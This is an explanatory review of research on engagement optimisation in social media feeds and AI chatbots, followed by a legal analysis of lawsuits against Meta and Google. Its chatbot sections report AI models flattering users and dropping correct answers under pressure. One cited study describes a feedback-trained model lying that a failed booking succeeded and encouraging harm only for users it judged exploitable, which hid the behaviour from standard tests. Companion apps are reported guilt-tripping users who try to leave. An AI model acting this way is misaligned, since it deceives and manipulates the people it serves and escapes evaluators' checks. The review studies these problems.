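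Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest helps, even though pressing it takes some effort. Suppose pressing it lowers the listener's utility by 0.5, and the singer's songs hold them twice as long as calm music. In the case with the ten-round threshold, the button lowers the threshold to six rounds. The proof assumes that users know what they like and that the system has worked out how each kind of user behaves, so real thresholds may be quite different. But the model still explains why telling people to curate their own feeds leaves much of the work to them.

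### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's engagement ranking showed people with what they said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

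The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological lists in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary. A difference of 0.06 would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and a difference of 0.47 would move it to about the 68th.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
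| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm picked were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks, which made them a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The clear mismatch with users' preferences was in politics, where the algorithm picked tweets that people said they wanted less.

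Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, and the engagement ranking had chosen half of them, so a platform that could choose from all its tweets could perhaps do better.

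Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024, using 715 people's answers about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. The accounts that people followed tended to post things in line with those people's values (an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts went slightly against the users' values (−0.15). Democrats had the larger mismatch, and the Republicans' mismatch disappeared when the study was repeated.

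Replies may explain part of this. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue, and X gave predicted replies a heavy weight. Replying to an infuriating post may therefore lead the system to show more posts like it. The evidence for this step is thin. It comes from 961 recorded reactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the step still needs a proper causal test. The explanation does fit X's later admission that its reply weight had contributed to ragebait.

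### Facebook's 2018 experiment on everyone

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" began as an attempt to fix this problem. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company cited research suggesting that contact with loved ones is good for well-being and that passive scrolling may not be.

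But the new measure still rewarded comments, and people comment a lot when they are angry. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* described internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread better. One Polish party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. That is the party's own account, and it may have had other reasons for the change. By the time Facebook cut the weight given to reshares in 2020, creators had spent two years learning what the formula rewarded.

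The change reached everybody at once, so there was no comparison group for the public as a whole. Most experiments, by contrast, change the feed for only a small share of users. Politicians and publishers keep writing for the old feed, so these experiments miss any effect that comes from changes in what people post.

### Does hostile content keep people on the app?

Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, said that if the company kept optimising for likes, reshares and comments, "you're going to continue prioritizing polarizing, hateful content". In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the underlying assumption that such content raises engagement. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid from a random group any text that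 a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. This removed about 7 per cent of what that group would have seen.

A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9 per cent less) and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements. They spent about 1.8 minutes more on other sites such as Reddit, which gives any single company less reason to reduce toxic content. The toxicity of their own posts also fell, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter.

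Toxic posts hold people's attention. To find out whether this leaves people worse off, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments, although clicking earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read more posts of the same kind. There were signs that people wanted extra pay to read a hateful post, which suggests that they disliked it. They wanted no extra pay for a post that was merely profane, and many found it more entertaining than the clean version. Extra clicks can therefore come from content that people dislike or from content they enjoy.

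A much larger experiment in India shows that users may lose out when their feeds aren't personalised. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform of about 200 million users and replaced the ranked feeds of 2 million of them with randomly chosen posts. Over a month, these users viewed 27 per cent fewer toxic posts and spent 35 per cent less time on the app. Those who had previously seen very little toxic content saw more of it, about 13 posts a month compared with 10. Those who had seen the most cut their use sharply and reported spending more time on other apps. When users with the random feed saw a toxic post, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it. Kalra found no difference in political attitudes afterwards.

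Kalra concludes that people value personalised feeds, which is very plausible because a random feed is a poor product for almost anyone. But spending less time on an app doesn't prove that users are worse off, because time is the measure that Kleinberg and colleagues warn against. A rule that simply switched off personalisation would probably take away much of what people want, and it would expose some of them to more abuse.

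### Leaving Facebook, and the dispute over mental health

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how social media affects people's mood, two randomised experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. The sample was 35,000 people, according to the headline of PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). One group stayed off the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group stayed off for only the first week.

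On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. Both changes are small, about two percentile points for a typical person. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjust for testing several outcomes, since each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but new studies would need to confirm this.

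A small average gain from quitting can mean that the product seriously harms a few users. The average is the same whether everybody gains 0.06 or one person in ten gains 0.6 and the rest gain nothing. A regulator would reasonably treat the two cases differently, but can't distinguish them from the headline figures. Quitting also removes the whole product, including messages from friends, so the experiments measure the effect of Facebook and Instagram rather than of their optimisation targets.

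The argument about teenagers relies much more on surveys. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis lumped social media together with other screen use, and that the link is stronger for girls and for heavy users. Surveys like these also can't easily show whether technology use makes teenagers unhappy, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, says that causation remains debated, though meta-analyses, which pool many studies, consistently find an association between heavier use and worse mental health.

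Lerman also proposes a way that optimising for engagement could itself cause harm. Images of ideal bodies provoke envy and comparison, people react to them quickly and predictably, and a system trained on those reactions serves more of them. There is some evidence that short-video apps recommend more extreme dieting content to users at risk of eating disorders. If this is right, the harm falls on a vulnerable minority, and an experiment that measures the average effect on adults would mostly miss it. Many of the lawsuits against social media companies concern teenagers, whereas most of the experiments here recruited adults, so the small average effects are weak evidence for either side in those cases.

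### Harm to the public

A feed can harm people who never use it. If it makes a country's voters more hostile to each other, non-users also live with the result, while the users who became angrier may have enjoyed using it. Claims that feeds increase polarisation describe this kind of harm, but the best-known experiments testing them found no such effect.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed considerably changed what people saw and lowered their engagement, but none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. These large, careful studies are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of ranking makes people partisan.

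*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the null results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, which they assigned at random. Users who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in attitudes, as in the Meta studies. Those who switched it on used X more, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. They also began to follow conservative activists. People kept following such accounts after switching the algorithm off, so turning it off could do little to undo the algorithm's earlier influence.

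The people who switched the algorithmic feed on came from a minority of about 1,200 who had previously chosen the chronological feed, so they may not be typical. Switching the algorithmic feed on or off didn't affect polarisation or well-being. It's also debatable whether the shift in opinion was a harm, since people change their minds for many reasons and a conservative might welcome this change.

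In a more recent experiment, researchers gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. A third feed, which limited the reach of the most extreme and prolific posters, showed less outrage, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed.

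*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports the longest of these tests, which lasted six months. The 9,386 participants were randomly assigned either to keep their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to receive one of five alternative rankings intended to inform people or reduce hostility. Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. That is tiny for an individual, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

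The companies lost very little engagement from the changes. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Although the new rankings were a little better for the public, users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not improve. So a law that protects users from their feeds won't necessarily protect everyone else.

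## Do AI chatbots face the same conflict?

AI chatbots face much the same conflict as feeds, because a company can profit from answers that please users or keep them talking without doing them any good. The clearest evidence concerns flattery by general assistants and emotional pressure from companion chatbots, which people form ongoing friendships or romances with. It is harder to show that the makers of the large assistants aim for longer use, and flat-fee subscriptions give them some reason not to.

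Chatbots can cause harm in a different way, though. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed tempts the impulsive self into something the reflective self would reject. But someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have thought about it carefully and still be wrong, so asking people for their considered opinion is less likely to correct a chatbot than a feed.

### How approval turns into flattery

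In 2023 researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants for sycophancy (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also gave more favourable feedback on writing that the user claimed as their own.

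To find out why, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared, and had a model label each pair on 23 features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent.

Training can turn a small bias of this kind into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the steps from the raters to the reward model, which learns to predict their choices, and then to the chatbot. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

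new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 60 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.41 points higher than correction, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows how often the chatbot agrees after optimisation, both in this case and when raters prefer the correction.

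| Strength of optimisation (β) | 60% of raters' choices favour agreement | 60% of raters' choices favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

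A developer could subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with the user. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20 per cent. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, however, because users often only hint at what they believe and a chatbot can endorse a belief by leaving things out.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. That person may share the misconception, so an answer that agrees with it looks correct to them. Thumbs-up buttons collect this kind of rating.

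### What the 2026 measurements add

Preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the first stage of training to the released product. It gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

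Even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards the claim, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected in conversation, but every later version gave way more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later models were about as likely to abandon a firmly held answer as an uncertain one. A developer who stopped training on approval might therefore make a model less likely to give in to objections without removing its tendency to move towards a claim.

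The models in this study are much smaller than today's leading assistants, so the results are better evidence about causes than about how often ChatGPT or Claude flatters users now. In earlier tests summarised by Yao and colleagues, chat models dropped a correct answer under challenge 10 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the wording, so a product's "sycophancy rate" means little unless the test is described. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers had not checked whether users perceive the behaviour as sycophantic.

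### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

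The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what that signal measured.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model. But the A/B test was unlikely to expose sycophancy, because it relied on users' approval, as did the new reward.

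OpenAI's A/B tests also measure "usage patterns". In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that this version had beaten other candidates partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back each day. If so, OpenAI trained it on approval and also selected it partly for return visits.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy because some users will discover that the advice was bad, though others may still be satisfied after a year of flattery.

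### Training on whether people keep talking

A company can also optimise directly for continued use. In 2023 researchers at the companion app Chai described training a reward model on signs that users would continue a conversation. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In tests on new users, this method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and increased retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30 per cent.

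Retention, like time spent, doesn't show whether people come back because the chatbot is funny or because it makes them feel guilty for leaving. If a company trains a chatbot on approval and then picks the version with the highest retention, that choice can favour any flattery the training produced, along with anything else that brings people back.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, examines what a model might learn from users' reactions. They repeatedly trained a small open model, which already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel but its booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to people who wanted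 to take drugs or commit violence, and learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The problem would barely have shown in an average across all users. This version of the model also scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

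Attempts to fix this had mixed results. The behaviour largely persisted even when safety datasets made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting success but began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

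Other language models played all the users, and the researchers wrote the clues that marked some of them as gullible. The effect persisted, though, when the descriptions left out gullibility. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not that any company's product has learned to cause such harm. Companies do have a good reason to train on users' reactions, which help to personalise the product.

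### When users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives an app a chance to delay them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with each of six companion apps and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

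| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was suggesting the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed the chatbot would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm.

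*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such manipulation is a design choice, since Flourish did none of it. That seems right in the sense that a company can avoid it, but the replies don't show what the other companies optimised for. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy character may reflect its creator's taste. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published a method for making conversations longer.

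In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they averaged 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement is therefore relative to a very low baseline, though an extra minute or so per goodbye could add up over millions of conversations.

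Curiosity explained the effect of that message. The more aggressive replies made people angry, and some wrote back to complain. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and these attempts to leave raised the engagement metric.

The tactics can also harm the company. In the final experiment, they made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. As with Facebook's extra notifications, a design might do well in a short test but lose users over a year.

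Two 2026 studies found similar behaviour, though neither repeated the count. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, told the characters in five popular apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most characters expressed sadness or pressed the researcher to justify the decision. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman said that her companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. Another user had written the character, based on a mentally ill man in a novel. The interviews show that such behaviour can happen but not how often, because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online.

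### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by MIT and OpenAI, the largest controlled study of emotional effects covered here. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

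People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But each person decided how long to talk, so this association, like the one in the surveys of teenagers, doesn't show which causes which. Average loneliness across all participants fell slightly, but without a group that used no chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, was responsible.

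The engaging voice raised use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. But people who had it were less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, though this advantage faded with heavy use. A warmer design that increases engagement therefore isn't necessarily more harmful. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day and most had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

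An August 2026 review by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, found little scientific support so far for general causal links between particular design features and emotional harm (*AI Chatbots*, 2026). The commission still recommended legislation because some individual cases were so severe, including suicides that have led to lawsuits. It also saw no point in a separate policy for companion apps, since people turn to general assistants for the same kind of support.

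### What each business model rewards

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, often all three. Rauh and colleagues found that all five of the apps they tested sold a virtual currency, and three gave users some of it each day for opening the app. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. In Replika, the companion stood in the background of the subscription page and reacted happily when the user bought things for it. Companies profit from attachment most directly through in-app purchases, because someone who feels responsible for a character has more reason to buy it a present.

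A company that sells subscriptions earns more when users renew. A subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes and leaves pays as much as one who stays all day. The one who stays costs more to serve, because a chatbot has to compute every new answer, whereas a feed can show another existing post for very little. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them much more than expected.

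Advertising changes this. Suppose an hour of conversation costs the company $0.40, a subscriber pays $20 a month, and advertisements bring in $0.60 an hour.

| Use per month | Profit from a subscriber | Profit from a user who sees advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $20 − $4 = $16 | $6 − $4 = $2 |
| 60 hours | $20 − $24 = −$4 | $36 − $24 = $12 |

A subscription business profits most from subscribers who rarely visit, although they may also cancel. An advertising business gains from every extra hour of use. A company that charges by the amount of text its models process, as many do for business customers, also earns more when use rises.

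OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, longer conversations give it more opportunities to show advertisements. A chatbot can also support advertising without showing advertisements itself. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram.

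### What companies say about time spent

OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. It said so in August 2025, adding that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do, and again when it announced advertising. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertisements out of its chatbot Claude, arguing that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to increase how long people spend and how often they return. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so this promise costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

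Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. The company withdrew a model that test users had liked, and in 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also lost money on heavy subscribers, which gave it a financial reason not to encourage long sessions for their own sake.

But time spent is only one engagement metric. In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. *The New York Times* reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that goal and still truthfully deny that it optimises for time. Daily visits may well mean that a product is useful, but a company that runs a feed could make the same argument.

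### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that chatbots are the next step after search engines and social media, and share their tendency to put engagement and revenue before the public's welfare. He therefore wants regulators to adapt the legal tools proposed for social media. The comparison works reasonably well for advertising and companion apps, but less well for other products.

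A chatbot writes each reply itself, for one person, and can draw on everything that person has told it, whereas a feed can only promote what somebody has posted. Optimising a chatbot for a target can therefore affect every sentence it writes. Harm is also harder to detect from outside, because no other user sees the reply and, as Williams and colleagues found, a model may behave well with almost everyone else. The company will also find it harder to argue in court that it merely passed on other people's words.

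Long use is also much weaker evidence of harm for a chatbot than for a feed. A programmer may run an assistant all day to get work done. Another user may send ten messages because the first nine answers were bad, so a better model would lower the count. A legal limit on hours or messages would treat the programmer the same as someone who can't stop using a companion app. To distinguish them, regulators would need to know what people were using the chatbot for, which would mean reading conversations that are often more private than anything on a feed.

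The cost of computing each answer restrains chatbot companies more than companies that run feeds, but the restraint weakens as that cost falls. If the cost in the example fell from $0.40 to $0.05 an hour, the company would earn $17 a month from the subscriber who talks for 60 hours, instead of losing $4. The company would then have little reason to discourage heavy use, and if heavy users were also less likely to cancel, it would have a good reason to encourage it.

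## Can courts hold companies liable for optimising for engagement?

Courts can hold a company liable for a design that serves an engagement target. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury and a New Mexico judge both did so, in cases about social media and children. Liability rested on particular features, missing warnings or harm to the public, and the companies' engagement targets served as evidence of what they wanted and knew. Neither decision made it unlawful to aim for engagement. Families of people who died after using AI chatbots have sued on similar grounds, but the best-known of their cases settled before trial.

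### Turning a target into a claim

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. In a negligent design claim, the breach is building a feature that a reasonably careful company would have built differently. Evidence about targets can help prove this. If managers learn that late-night notifications make teenagers lose sleep, but keep the notifications because they raise daily use by 1 per cent, jurors can weigh that gain against the lost sleep.

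In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, and that a warning would have helped her avoid it. This argument fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a harmful design can keep only users who misjudge how much a visit will harm them. But the claim doesn't challenge the design itself, so a company might meet its duty to warn with a notice to parents and go on optimising as before.

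States have relied mostly on consumer protection law. Under the federal test, which many states follow in some form, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. A company that tells parents it doesn't aim for more screen time, while giving its staff goals for users' minutes per day, may be liable for the statement even if the goals are lawful.

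The deception theory had early success in the states' case against Meta. In a 2024 order, reproduced by FindLaw, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let much of the case go ahead. She held that an alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" about the risks to minors fitted readily within the states' laws.

### How design claims get past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The immunity also covers a publisher's usual decisions, such as whether to show, remove or rearrange a post.

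A claim can get past Section 230 if the company could have met its duty without changing what users post or how it publishes their posts. The leading example is *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 federal appeals court decision. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and three young men died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour shortly after one of them opened it. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. The court let the suit proceed because the claim concerned Snap's own product, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing users' messages.

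Ranking by engagement is a harder case. The company owns the ranking system, but the system chooses which users' posts to show, which looks very much like publishing. Appeals courts disagree on whether it is. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one held that recommending posts to people likely to be interested in them is part of publishing. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and therefore outside Section 230 immunity. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds.

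The thousands of suits over young people's use of social media went mainly to two judges, who differed over which claims could proceed. In California's state courts, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held in 2023 that families could sue for negligence, because features such as endless scrolling might harm a child whatever the posts contained. She dismissed their claims for strict product liability, which wouldn't have required proof of carelessness. In the federal cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers assessed each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and filters that alter a user's appearance, but held that Section 230 blocked design claims about engagement-based ranking, endless feeds and the lack of default time limits. Families could still argue that the companies should have warned them about the risks of those features.

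The families in federal court mostly could not argue that the optimisation target itself was a design defect, though they could still use it to show what a company knew. The state court gave families more latitude, and the first trial took place there.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The claimant, Kaley, identified as K.G.M. in court papers, was 20 at the time of the trial. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which both settled before the trial.

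Kaley's lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". Because of Section 230, Kuhl told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

Jurors also saw internal Meta documents about its youngest users. According to one memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. According to another document, to succeed with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Reuters reported that the lawyers confronted Mark Zuckerberg with emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he aimed for double-digit percentage increases in time spent. A later document listed milestones for Instagram's average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that the company had since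 moved away from goals for time spent.

The memo about 11-year-olds shows that Meta tracked a metric and knew that children below its age limit were using the app, but not that anyone trained a model to raise that metric. Zuckerberg's emails come much closer to showing an optimisation target, because teams can use a goal for time spent to decide which version of a feature to prefer.

On causation, the jurors had to decide whether negligence by the companies behind Instagram and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems. Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause. A jury can therefore accept that a child had a painful home life and still find that an app made things materially worse.

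On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent in their design and at fault for failing to warn, by votes of 10 to 2. A civil verdict in California needs nine votes. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, which pay for the injury, and $3 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant. Meta's share was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. The jury evidently thought the companies' conduct was worse than careless, because punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than for the rest of the case.

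On 9 June, Kuhl refused the companies' request to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and again rejected their Section 230 defence (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes her as finding the evidence at trial "sufficient". The centre represents Kaley, but the quotation is unsurprising because a judge at this stage asks only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. In MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Meta acknowledges that verdicts are very hard to overturn and predicts that it will win on appeal. Meta appealed in July, and Google had also appealed by late August, according to Scientific American (2026).

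The appeal matters more than the $6 million. If the higher court adopts Gonzalez Rogers's narrower view, it could hold that infinite scroll and autoplay are ways of publishing other people's videos. Much of Kaley's case would then fail, even if no judge disputed her injuries.

### New Mexico's two-stage case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. On 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. This part of the case mainly concerned Meta's claims about the safety of its platforms, especially from adults who prey on children. According to PPC Land, the jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. This kind of penalty depends on the number of violations, so the state didn't have to prove what each child had suffered.

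In May the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, heard a second stage of the case, without a jury, to decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or public health. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the state asked for abatement, an order to fix the problem. On 6 August Biedscheid ruled for the state.

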